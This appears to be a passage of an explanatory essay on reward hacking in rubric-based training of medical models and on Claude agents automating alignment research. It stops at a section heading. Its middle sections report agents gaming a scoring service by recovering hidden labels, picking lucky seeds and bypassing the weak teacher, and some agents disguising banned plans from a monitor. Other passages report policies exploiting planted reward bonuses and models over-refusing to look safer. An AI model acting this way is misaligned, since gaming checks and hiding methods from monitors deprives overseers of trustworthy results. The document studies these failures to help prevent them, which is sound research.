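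score = (points of all items met, including negative ones) / (total of the positive points)

Suppose a rubric has items worth +5, +3, +2 and −4, so the positive points total 10. A careful answer that meets the first two items scores 8/10, or 0.8. An answer that includes everything meets all three positive items but also triggers the penalty, scoring (10 − 4)/10, or 0.6. If the verifier misses the penalty, the same answer scores 1.0. Including everything therefore scores higher on average than the careful answer if the verifier misses the penalty more than half the time.

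That answer would also score 1.0 with a perfect verifier if the rubric's author had never thought of the −4 item. The training score is the same whether the verifier misses the item or the rubric omits it, but a better verifier can correct the score only if the item is in the rubric.

### Credit the verifier should not have given

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, set out to separate these two faults. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 12,519 medical questions or 19,806 science questions. For each subject, they did one run with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three newer models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), which took no part in training, then marked the same answers against the same rubrics. On the untrained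 model's answers, the strong verifier agreed with the panel's majority on about 92% of rubric items in both subjects. The weak verifier agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated what share of the credit the policy had newly earned on checklist items was rejected by all three panel members. With the weak verifier, the share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise under the weak verifier, so the small size of the first policy doesn't explain the rise.

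Results were similar on HealthBench, which used yet another model as the judge. The untrained model scored 0.214. Training with the weak verifier raised the score to a peak of 0.293 at step 200, but it fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong verifier, the score ended at 0.316. Training with the weak verifier helped at first, but the scores that verifier assigned kept rising after the HealthBench score had stopped improving.

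The researchers sorted 53,447 wrongly credited items by type. In 36% of them, the item had several requirements and the verifier gave credit for meeting only some of them. In 35%, the verifier gave credit for something the answer implied but never stated, or for a claim without the required explanation. In the rest, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the types occurred in nearly the same proportions. Replacing the verifier's language model with a stronger one may therefore reduce the number of errors without eliminating any type.

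The panel is a better reference than the weak verifier, but it can also be wrong. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges with medical and science experts on a separate set of answers, the strong verifier matched the experts about as well as the panel members did, so some of the credit that the panel rejected in the strong-verifier runs may have been deserved.

Calling three leading models at every check is expensive, so the study also tried a test that needs no outside judge. The researchers put the rubric in the policy's prompt, had it write ten answers to each question, and calculated how likely the same policy would have been to write those answers without the rubric:

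Δ = average of [log p(answer | question) − log p(answer | question and rubric)]

Δ is a per-token average, and a value near zero means the policy already answers much as it would if given the rubric. In all four runs, Δ rose and fell with the panel's score (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of the score's peak, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training. But Δ compares the policy with the rubric, so it can't measure anything the rubric leaves out.

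### Planting a flaw in the judge

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly when reward hacking starts or which weakness of the judge caused it. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by adding a known weakness to the reward. They took an ordinary rubric score and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever the answer contained a chosen feature. The four features were certain words, phrases of blessing, praise of the answer itself, and a particular format. They trained Qwen3-4B with each bonus on HealthBench questions and on a set of general instructions, and hacking developed in six of the eight runs.

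On the medical questions, the policy began to exploit the bonus for blessings at about step 68, the bonus for certain words at step 91 and the bonus for self-praise at step 460. It adopted features sooner if they already tended to appear in good answers, probably because training reinforced them along with those answers. The untrained model scored 42.8 on HealthBench, and training without a bonus raised this to 47.4. Training with the bonus for blessings raised it only to 43.2. The bonus for self-praise, which the policy was slowest to exploit, did the most damage, lowering the score to 36.1.

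Because the researchers knew when hacking began, they could test ways of detecting it. Their detection agent is given the questions, rubrics, answers and total scores from training, but not the bonus. It compares early answers with late ones, guesses what the shortcut is, counts how often it appears and narrows down the step when it took hold. Over the six runs, the best version's estimates were off by a total of 120 steps, 82 of them from one run where the hacking spread slowly. General coding agents were off by 198 to 420 steps in total. Two simpler monitors, which looked at one step at a time, missed the hacking in three of the six runs.

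The agent is therefore good at identifying when a single, planted shortcut began. All six test runs contained hacking, so the comparison can't show how often the agent raises false alarms. The two runs in which hacking never developed would have been a natural way to check. Planted words and self-praise are also easy to count once someone suspects them, whereas an answer that buries an emergency referral under correct but unnecessary advice has no telltale phrase to count.

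### What the rubric leaves out

Mahmoud and colleagues found this second kind of fault in their best medical run, which used the strong verifier. They compared the trained model's answers with the untrained model's on 500 questions, using the three panel models as judges. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. The judges also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric, and the researchers repeated this on HealthBench questions.

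| Rating without a rubric | Study's own questions, before and after training | HealthBench questions, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 → 5.63 | 4.60 → 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 → 4.00 | 4.78 → 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 → 2.80 | 5.42 → 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 → 4.82 | 5.82 → 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 → 5.61 | 5.11 → 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 → 3.89 | 4.64 → 4.41 |

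The likely reason is that rubrics mostly reward answers for including specific content. In the study's rubrics, 90.2% of the weight rewarded inclusion, and only 8.6% rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content. Rubric writers can list the facts an answer should contain much more easily than all the ways it might mislead. Over training, the share of inclusion credit the model earned rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its share of avoidance credit fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers, which are very easy to add, rose from 25.6% to 60.4%, and answers almost tripled in length. HealthBench puts 22.5% of its weight on avoidance, and the overall rating fell less there, which fits this explanation. However, the evidence is correlational, and each setting had only one training run.

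The trained model also made more false claims, apparently mostly because it made more claims of every kind. On the study's own questions, higher scores for including things were associated with more false claims, but hardly at all with a higher proportion of false claims. A patient still has to pick out the right advice from among more errors.

The judges without a rubric were not neutral either, because they were instructed to count false claims and to rate a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. This standard is sensible for medical advice, but it favours the untrained model's style, and judges with different instructions might have found a smaller gap. The HealthBench score can't settle the question, because it is also a rubric score. It rose by about 0.10 in the same run where the judges' overall rating of the answers fell.

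A stronger verifier reduced the decline in overall quality. In medicine, GPT-5.4's ratings fell by 2.26 points with the weak verifier and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, they fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

### Changing how the marks add up

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes part of the damage to combining checklist items in a weighted sum. A model that misses the one decision that matters can make up the points with easier items. A correct decision to send someone to hospital may earn no more than a reminder to drink water, which takes far less medical reasoning. After training on such a sum, a model answered "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters. The answer failed both physician-written criteria for that case, one of which was that it not bury the referral in verbose text.

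The study measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench, each out of 100. Coverage is the score on each question's own rubric. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians agreed on and the researchers kept out of training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. The model trained here is Qwen3-4B.

| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
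|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same items, in groups that must hold together | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same items, one overall score from the judge | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Protocol-level rubrics | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Neither shorter answers nor tripling the weight of critical items helped much. A penalty for moving away from the original model restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to stop the model from learning.

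The last row is the study's proposal. A language model sorts the rubric's items into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation, such as ruling out emergencies, choosing tests and deciding where the patient should go next. It rewrites each group as one paragraph and adds a failure clause, for example that the answer must not delay urgent care. A group earns its points only if every requirement in it holds:

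reward = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ

Here wₖ is the sum of the absolute weights in group k, and sₖ is 1 if the answer passes every item in the group and 0 otherwise. In the earlier example, suppose the +5, +3 and −4 items form one group, worth 12, and the +2 item forms another. The careful answer earns 12/14, or 0.86. The answer that includes everything triggers the penalty, so it loses the first group and earns 2/14, or 0.14. If the verifier misses the penalty, that answer still scores 1.0. Grouping therefore stops easy items from making up for a failure only when the verifier detects that failure.

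Protocol-level rubrics recovered only 10.8 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness that the weighted sum lost, which left the model 17 points below where it started. They mostly slowed the decline. On a sample of 300 questions, appropriateness under the weighted sum fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps. With protocol-level rubrics, it was still 50.3 at that point but fell to 35.3 by the end. Points from different groups still add up, so extra material still raises the score, and the answers grew to more than three times their original length.

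In medicine, asking the judge for one overall score worked just as well as using protocol-level rubrics, and it required no regrouping. The medical results are therefore better evidence against the weighted sum than for protocol-level rubrics. The science results support these rubrics more clearly. They recovered 7.5 points, and none of the simpler changes recovered more than 3.2.

The study attributes the remaining shortfall to a trade-off, in which the untrained model seems appropriate because it answers conservatively and leaves a lot out. One of its own comparisons makes this less convincing. A model trained to imitate sample answers, with no reinforcement learning, scored 66.3 for appropriateness and had slightly higher coverage than the model trained with protocol-level rubrics, though it lost 5.7 points on a medical exam. Each sample answer was the best of six by rubric score, so mild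 selection by rubric did no visible harm to appropriateness, while 300 steps of reinforcement learning reduced it greatly.

All these scores come from one judge model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It agreed with physicians almost as well as the average physician did (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect), but clearly less well on whether an answer was suitably detailed or simple (0.45 against 0.57). Two judges without rubrics both preferred the untrained model to the one trained on a weighted sum. They disagreed about the model trained on protocol-level rubrics. Among pairs with a clear winner, one judge preferred the untrained model in 33% and the other in 80%.

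The same study offers a way to find problems before any training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and recorded how the reward changed. Under the weighted sum, naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. The check correctly identified the problem with the weighted sum. It also revealed a weakness in the protocol-level rubrics, under which adding a needless test lowered the reward by 5.8 points but deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 2.2.

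### Shortcuts in diagnostic training

Diagnosis looks easier to score than advice because each training case comes with a correct disease. In *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 959 pathology cases. The model first lists up to ten possible diseases and requests tests, then uses the results to choose one disease. A larger model, used as the verifier, decides whether any disease on the list matches the true diagnosis.

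The policy took two shortcuts. It gave vague diagnoses that could match many diseases, and the verifier accepted them. It also added rare diseases to the list for every case, because occasionally one of them was right. Some of the additions were impossible, such as a disease that patients of that sex cannot get.

Their reward for a correct disease in place i of a list of n is

R = e^(−i/τ) / Σⱼ e^(−j/τ), with j running from 1 to n

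The formula gives a higher score when a correct disease is near the top and when the list is shorter. But with τ at 0.8, the value used for the first list, the formula alone does little to discourage padding. A correct disease at the top of a list of five scores 0.715, and adding five rare diseases below it lowers the score only to 0.713.

Hua and colleagues therefore added a penalty of 0.3 for diagnoses that contradict the true one or do not exist. To catch vague answers, they gave the verifier a list of diseases that doctors had considered and rejected in the same case. A proposed diagnosis that fits most of the diseases on the list is too vague to count and also gets the penalty. Only 384 of the 959 cases had such a list.

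The trained model included the right disease in its first list in 64.8% of test cases and chose it as the final diagnosis in 38.2%. The figures were 49.6% and 30.1% for a model of the same size that learned by imitating worked examples. Replacing the ranking formula with a simple reward for any correct entry gave 62.4% and 31.4%, and added about two diseases to each list. These comparisons support reinforcement learning and the ranking formula, but neither isolates the effect of the penalty. The trained model still gave some vague answers despite the penalty. For a tumour on a woman's eyelid, which was Kaposi sarcoma, its first list had ten entries, eight of them some kind of "metastatic" tumour, including plain "metastatic tumor".

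*Building Medical Superintelligence* describes an October 2026 Microsoft study in which an AI system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard simulated cases, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. The cases had known answers, so this result is much easier to check than a rubric score for open-ended advice.

Doctors also need to talk to patients, and *DOCTOR-R1* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) rewards this directly. After each turn of a simulated consultation, a judge scores the model on eight qualities, one of which is empathy and clarity. This could encourage the model to repeat expressions of empathy, because a reassuring phrase can earn credit each time. In the runs with planted flaws, the policy exploited the bonus for blessings first, which suggests that a policy could learn this habit quickly.

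On MAQuE, a test using simulated consultations, training raised the model's empathy score from 43.2 to 93.8 and its diagnostic accuracy from 49% to 60%. The empathy score doesn't show whether the model gave one well-timed reassurance or repeated the same sentence in every turn. People without medical training also preferred the model's conversations for empathy, which is some evidence that its reassurances weren't obviously mechanical. Empathy scores are a poor guide to accuracy, since GPT-5 scored 47.8 for empathy on the same test but diagnosed 67% of cases correctly.

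Lai and colleagues added a veto to the reward so that a kind manner couldn't make up for dangerous advice. An unsafe turn scores −1, and a turn with unsound reasoning or false medical claims scores −0.75. Only turns that pass these checks get a weighted average of all eight scores. Without any turn-by-turn reward, accuracy was 52% and the empathy score was 63.2. That comparison doesn't show how much the veto contributed, because it removes the veto and the empathy score together.

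The veto also depends on the judge detecting the danger. The judge here is Qwen3-8B, the model the policy started from. Mahmoud and colleagues tested a larger model from that family, Qwen3-30B-A3B, as a possible verifier. It matched their panel on only 62% of medical rubric items, and nearly all of its errors were credit that the panel would not have given.

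## Claude agents working on an alignment research problem

The developers of a medical chatbot know roughly what a good answer contains. Someone might give an AI research agent a much vaguer goal, such as "advance the field". A useful tool, a surprising theorem or many papers that nobody needs could all satisfy it. One way to make the goal manageable is to pick a single problem whose solutions a computer can score.

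In April 2026, Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published an experiment in which Claude agents worked on a problem from alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. The agents scored far higher than human researchers had. They also found several ways to raise the score without solving the problem, and the researchers had predicted none of them.

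### A weak teacher and a strong student

People may have to supervise AI systems that are better than they are at the task. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) proposed studying this by having a small model stand in for the human. They train the small model on correct labels, then have it label new examples, which it does with some mistakes. They train a large model on those labels and compare it with a copy trained on correct labels, whose performance is the ceiling.

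The large model could simply learn to copy its teacher's mistakes. But it may already know a lot about the task from its earlier training, in which case the teacher's imperfect labels only have to bring that knowledge out. A measure called performance gap recovered (PGR) shows how well this works:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Suppose the teacher gets 60% of test examples right and the ceiling is 80%. A student that learns from the teacher and gets 75% right has recovered 15 of the 20 points between the teacher and the ceiling, so its PGR is 0.75. The PGR is 0 if the student does no better than its teacher and 1 if it reaches the ceiling despite the teacher's mistakes.

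In the original experiments at OpenAI, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on standard language tasks when its teacher was roughly as capable as GPT-2. An adjustment that reinforced the student's confidence in its own predictions raised this to nearly 80%. When the task was to predict which chatbot replies people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap.

Calculating a PGR requires correct labels, both to train the ceiling model and to score the student. Researchers have these labels in the experiment, but nobody has them in the situation it imitates, where people supervise a system they can't check.

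### Nine agents and a scoring service

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. The student had to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred.

Each agent worked in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with tools for training models and code for several existing methods. The agents posted findings on a shared forum and uploaded code for the others to reuse. The researchers removed the correct labels from the sandboxes. To test an idea, an agent sent its student's predictions to a separate scoring service, which returned the PGR. Agents could do this any number of times.

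For the human baseline, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days. They worked a combined 800 hours, which cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. With the made-up accuracies above, the humans' student would get 64.6% of examples right and the agents' student 79.4%.

The baseline doesn't show what human researchers could do with the same resources. Two people adapted published methods for a week, while the agents started from those people's code, had hundreds of hours and could invent their own methods. The 0.97 is also the highest of many scores on the same test examples, so some of it may be luck. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited submissions effectively turned their test set into a validation set, which is data used to choose between methods. The same data can't also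 give an unbiased measure of the chosen method's performance.

Some of the agents' methods are easy to explain. One trained the student first on the half of the examples that the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them in smaller steps. It scored 0.68, about three times the human baseline. Another, which scored 0.93, relied partly on the fact that a preference between two replies shouldn't depend on their order. It adjusted the student towards predictions that were confident and stayed the same when the replies were swapped, which can be checked without labels.

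### Trying the methods elsewhere

The researchers then applied two of the agents' methods to different tasks, judging whether solutions to maths problems and coding problems were correct. They could adjust settings but not change the methods. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, which was still double the human baseline for coding. The other method reached 0.75 on maths but worsened performance on coding. It relied heavily on the student's own predictions before training, which were much weaker for code.

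They also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78. It estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong and corrects the doubtful ones, using the large model's own preferences as a guide. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise, because the preferences were too weak on production data to correct much. The researchers had measured these preferences in the simplest way, asking the model to choose A or B, and they suspect a richer measure would have worked better.

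The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports in its headline that the results "vanished in production". That is a broad conclusion to draw from one trial of one method, which was not the highest-scoring one. Still, Wen and colleagues draw the related conclusion that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models they worked with.

### Shortcuts to a higher score

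The researchers wanted the student to learn from its weak teacher, but the score measured only whether the predictions were right. The agents exploited this gap in four ways. The last column of the table follows from how each shortcut works.

| Shortcut | How it raised the score | On new examples of the same task |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset patterns | The most common answer to a maths problem was usually right. Coding solutions could be grouped by the model that wrote them, and some groups were right more often. | Can still work |
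| Lucky random seeds | An agent trained many students that differed only in their random starting conditions, kept the highest scorer and used it to train the next generation. | The lucky part of the gain disappears |
| Recovered labels | An agent changed some of its predictions and worked out hidden labels from the change in score. | The gain disappears |
| Running the code | An agent ran coding solutions against tests it had written, which revealed the correct labels. | Still works |

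Running the code was unwanted here because the teacher stands in for a person supervising work that is too hard to check. An agent that bypasses the teacher learns nothing about that situation. In most other settings, running the code would be sensible.

Picking lucky seeds is a case of choosing the best-looking of many candidates. If random starting conditions alone made PGR vary with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of 20 runs of the same method would score about 0.09 above the method's true average.

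Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions suppressed the shortcuts only when the limit was extremely tight, at around 10 submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical limit, the agents used the same shortcuts but rationed their submissions more carefully. Most of these shortcuts need few submissions. An agent that recovers labels only for the five examples it is least sure about needs a handful, and running code needs none until the agent submits for its final score. A limit tight enough to prevent this would also deprive agents running honest experiments of feedback.

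Patches had a similar weakness. Each one blocked a route that the researchers knew about, but the scoring service still rewarded correct predictions however an agent had obtained them, and the agents found new routes.

The researchers had also prepared for methods that learn the quirks of one dataset. As a standard check, they included examples in each test from a different source or of greater difficulty. Methods that exploited patterns in the maths and coding data still passed, because the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right in the new source too, and agents can run hard programs as well as easy ones. Fresh examples would expose recovered labels and lucky seeds only if the agents had never received scores on them, but the scoring service had included the harder examples from the start.

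A different kind of task is a stronger test of a method. A chat reply has no final answer to count and no code to run, so the researchers used chat preferences for the main experiment and kept maths and coding for checking the results. The best method's scores of 0.94 and 0.47 on those tasks are therefore better evidence that it works than its 0.97 in the main experiment.

Anthropic detected and disqualified the entries that used shortcuts. These were recognisable solutions in the sense used earlier, since anyone who reads that a method runs the code can see that it doesn't use the teacher. The scoring service received only predictions, so it couldn't check whether a method used the teacher.

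### Vague starting points

The researchers gave each of the nine agents a different, deliberately vague starting point. For example, they suggested that one use tools for examining a model's internal workings and that another think about giving some training examples more weight. A second team of nine agents started without such suggestions. These agents soon settled on a few similar ideas, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. They made much slower progress but still reached almost three times the human baseline.

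To track this convergence, Wen and colleagues sorted the agents' ideas into 11 families of methods and calculated the Shannon entropy of the mix. If a share pₖ of the agents is working on family k, the entropy is

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

Entropy is 0 bits when all nine agents work on the same family and about 3.2 bits when each works on a different one. If six agents work on self-training and three on one other family, it is 0.9 bits. Entropy collapsed quickly in the team without starting points and stayed higher in the other team.

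The agents did worse with more detailed instructions. In one version, they had to follow a fixed workflow of proposing an idea, planning, writing code, running tests and then training in full. This led them to start compute-heavy training runs before checking whether an idea's basic assumption was true. Agents without a workflow first ran experiments that needed little compute. In another version, Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas in advance. Many of those ideas were again about self-training, and many that sounded principled didn't work. These comparisons come from development runs that the researchers did not repeat at full scale.

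Leaving part of a task unspecified can help, depending on the part. The vague starting points let the agents adapt their methods to what they found, but the score didn't specify how they had to get their predictions right, and they bypassed the teacher. A designer who wants agents to adapt without exploiting the score in this way has to forbid some methods and leave the rest open, and this experiment showed how hard it is to list the forbidden methods in advance.

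### Whether people could follow the ideas

The researchers could still understand the agents' methods, and they report that understanding and verifying them took far less time than coming up with them would have. They described most of the ideas as intuitive and simple, and a few as alien. Their example of an alien idea, which scored 0.75, represents each training example as a point in the strong model's internal map of meanings and checks whether the teacher gave nearby points the same label. This check and three related measures determine which half of the examples to keep. A person might not have thought of this combination but can follow each step.

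The methods' complexity, as measured by code length and by Claude's own ratings, rose with the score at first and then levelled off while the score kept rising.

Wen and colleagues expect hard-to-verify ideas to emerge eventually if developers optimise only for outcomes. One remedy they suggest is to train agents to make their work legible. But people may be able to follow a method and still not find what is wrong with it, and *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated alignment research could contain errors that human reviewers miss.

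Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) stresses that the problem was unusually well suited to automation because it was a crisp task, with clear criteria for success. Much of alignment research consists of fuzzy tasks, which lack such criteria. Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods will eventually help train agents to judge progress on fuzzy tasks. It also suggests that the main bottleneck in alignment research could shift from generating ideas to evaluating them.

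### Ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner extended the approach to ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train it out of a small open model. The agents had up to 48 hours, and each method got about 30 minutes of training on one graphics chip.

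Three to five public benchmarks measured each failure. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score that a method closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

An agent's score was the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third has an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of 0, so an agent couldn't neglect a benchmark and still score well.

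Several of the rules were meant to prevent shortcuts like those in the April experiment. Agents had to submit trained models instead of predictions, and they never saw the test examples. Before each run, a monitoring model read the agent's code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or learned from a stronger model. Each failure also had one additional benchmark that the agents couldn't see.

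The share of the gap that the best methods closed ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking. For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. Gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Using several benchmarks seems to have helped. One team optimised a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions planted in the material it is processing. The team closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark and 69% on another, but only 2% on a third, and on a fourth the gap widened by 12%.

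#### What the checks let through

An accepted method also could not significantly reduce the model's general knowledge, maths or ability to follow instructions. An earlier version of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* described the methods as "preserving general capability", and the later version changed this to "largely preserving". Instruction-following scores fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The check rejected only falls of more than roughly 11 to 13 points, so these five were close to the limit.

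Something similar happened when 12 agents tried to reduce ten failures at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. The highest-scoring submission got 48.0 but was rejected because it refused too many harmless requests, which is the easiest way for a model to look safer. The best submission that passed every check got 21.6, and it only just passed the one for excessive refusal, a problem that contributed to 69 of the 73 rejections. This resembles the result in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, where optimisation pushes whatever the proxy leaves out down to its minimum. Here, the minimum depended on how much loss the checks tolerated.

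High benchmark scores were also a limited guide to behaviour in more open-ended tests. The researchers used Petri, a tool in which one model invents situations to provoke misbehaviour and a judge rates the worst of it from 1 to 10. The untrained model scored 7.5 for deception. A method from the middle of the leaderboard lowered this to 5.4, while the winning method lowered it to 5.7. On prompt injection, the winning method improved the score by 6.6 points and a middling method improved it by 6.2. The researchers tested only four methods for each failure, so the pattern is tentative, but it suggests that much of the later progress on benchmarks did little to improve behaviour outside them.

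#### The comparison with 28 researchers

The human baseline was larger this time, with 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had published on at least one of the failures. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and people had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. For deception, Anthropic reports that human proposals closed 20% of the gap on average, while the agents closed 85% on average over several runs. But the agents' best method performed only 20% better than the best human proposal.

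The people had to submit their ideas without testing them, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, which inflates it. The geometric mean also penalises untested ideas especially heavily, since failing to improve on a single benchmark gives a score of 0. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability checks and scored above zero. A researcher who could have seen that result might have fixed the problem in an afternoon. Chen and colleagues see the comparison as support for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods and people refine them. They don't treat it as a direct comparison.

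#### Human ideas as starting points

The researchers also gave the agents human ideas as starting points. Thirty runs that each started from one of these ideas did about as well as 30 runs where the agents chose their own direction. Giving the five agents on a team five different human ideas didn't help either. In a test on jailbreaks, the ideas of these teams had an entropy of 1.9 bits at the start, compared with 1.5 for teams whose agents all shared one idea, but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods. By the second half of the search, entropy had fallen to about 0.4 bits for every type of team, and the teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead.

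This makes the benefit of different starting points in April look less general. The April comparison had one team in each condition, while the August test had seven. Other differences between the experiments could also explain the results. The August agents used a newer model, began with a shared survey of published methods and received detailed proposals instead of vague suggestions. Convergence may also matter less when the literature already contains a good method. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a variation on a published technique, and scores kept improving as the agents refined it.

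#### Cheating and a production model

A monitor reviewed the records of all 1,601 methods, including the agents' written reasoning, and found cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. Others imitated a benchmark's format or disguised a banned plan so the reviewer wouldn't recognize it. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for the failure it targeted, and none became a reported method. The 2.4% includes only cheating the monitor could detect. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most cases, because Opus 4.8's attempts still tend to appear in its reasoning, but warns that this may not be true of future models.

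Finally, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, before most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried over 50 sets of training data, and the best one, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the safety gap. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. The agent's 65% is a much better result on a production-scale model than the 0.5 points in April. However, it was measured with Petri audits, the same kind of audit the agent had used to choose the winning data. The comparison covers only the ten failures the agent was trying to fix, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

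## Agents given open scientific questions

The Claude agents that worked on alignment research had a score to improve. Many scientific questions don't come with one, so an agent has to decide what to investigate and when it has found an answer. If it works hard on a question that doesn't matter, it misses what people wanted even though it hasn't cheated on any test.

### A fish farm to cure ageing

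In *The Immortal Killifish Problem*, Moskowitz describes asking Claude Opus to "cure aging". The model considered several kinds of treatment and concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of a quick, reliable way to tell which ones work. It proposed an automated farm for killifish, small vertebrates with such short lives that researchers can test treatments for ageing on them much faster than on people.

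This is an anecdote about one prompt, not an experiment, and the immortal killifish of the title are hypothetical. But the proposal is realistic. Kim's *A fish's life* reports that Stanford researchers already study ageing with an automated system that cares for hundreds of killifish. The Simons Foundation's *Scientists Map Aging Across the Body of a Short-Lived Fish* (2026) reports that ageing killifish brains show misdirected immune activity and failing waste disposal, both key features of neurodegeneration in humans.

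Those similarities don't show that a treatment that helps fish will help people. Moskowitz uses the term "transfer hypothesis" for the assumption that progress on a narrow, measurable goal serves the wider one. A fish farm depends on several such assumptions. Researchers might assume that swimming speed shows how healthy an old fish is, that healthier old fish have aged more slowly, and that whatever slows ageing in fish also slows it in humans. If each assumption were 80% likely to hold, independently of the others, there would be only about a 50% chance that all three held.

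His example of a failed transfer hypothesis is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial. Patients who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppress those beats. The trial enrolled only patients whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed. After ten months on average, 43 patients taking the drugs had died from arrhythmia, compared with 16 taking a placebo. A more powerful search for drugs that suppress extra beats would only have found more drugs like these.

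### How the Station works

The Station is an environment in which AI agents choose their own lines of research. Its developers first used it for tasks with a score, as *The Station* (Chung and Du, 2025) describes. In October 2026, *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) reported what happened when they gave the agents questions that had no score.

Six agents take turns. Three run Gemini 3.1 Pro, two run Claude Opus 4.8 and one runs GPT-5.5. Every agent responds once per round, called a tick, and a run lasts 300 ticks, with no internet access or human help. The agents move between "rooms" with different functions. In one, an agent describes an experiment and a coding assistant carries it out. Another holds the agents' papers that a reviewer model has accepted. Others are for messages, public discussion and reflection. Each agent works alone for its first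 20 ticks and leaves after at most 150. Its replacement runs the same model and can inherit its private notes. At the end, a separate agent combines the findings into a report of about 8,000 words.

Du and Chung were concerned about the streetlight effect, named after the man who looks for his keys under a street lamp because the light is better there. Without a score, agents may choose easy questions and then justify them as important. The developers added two mechanisms to counter this:

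- **Supervisor.** One agent stops doing research and supervises the others. Each of them must propose a direction, explain why a human researcher would care about it, and pursue it for at least 60 ticks. The Supervisor rejects almost all requests to change direction earlier, and it may not suggest directions of its own.
- **Meta Reflection.** Every 50 ticks, each agent must review its own work from the point of view of an outside expert. GPT-5.5 writes these reviews, whichever model the agent normally runs.

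### What the agents discovered

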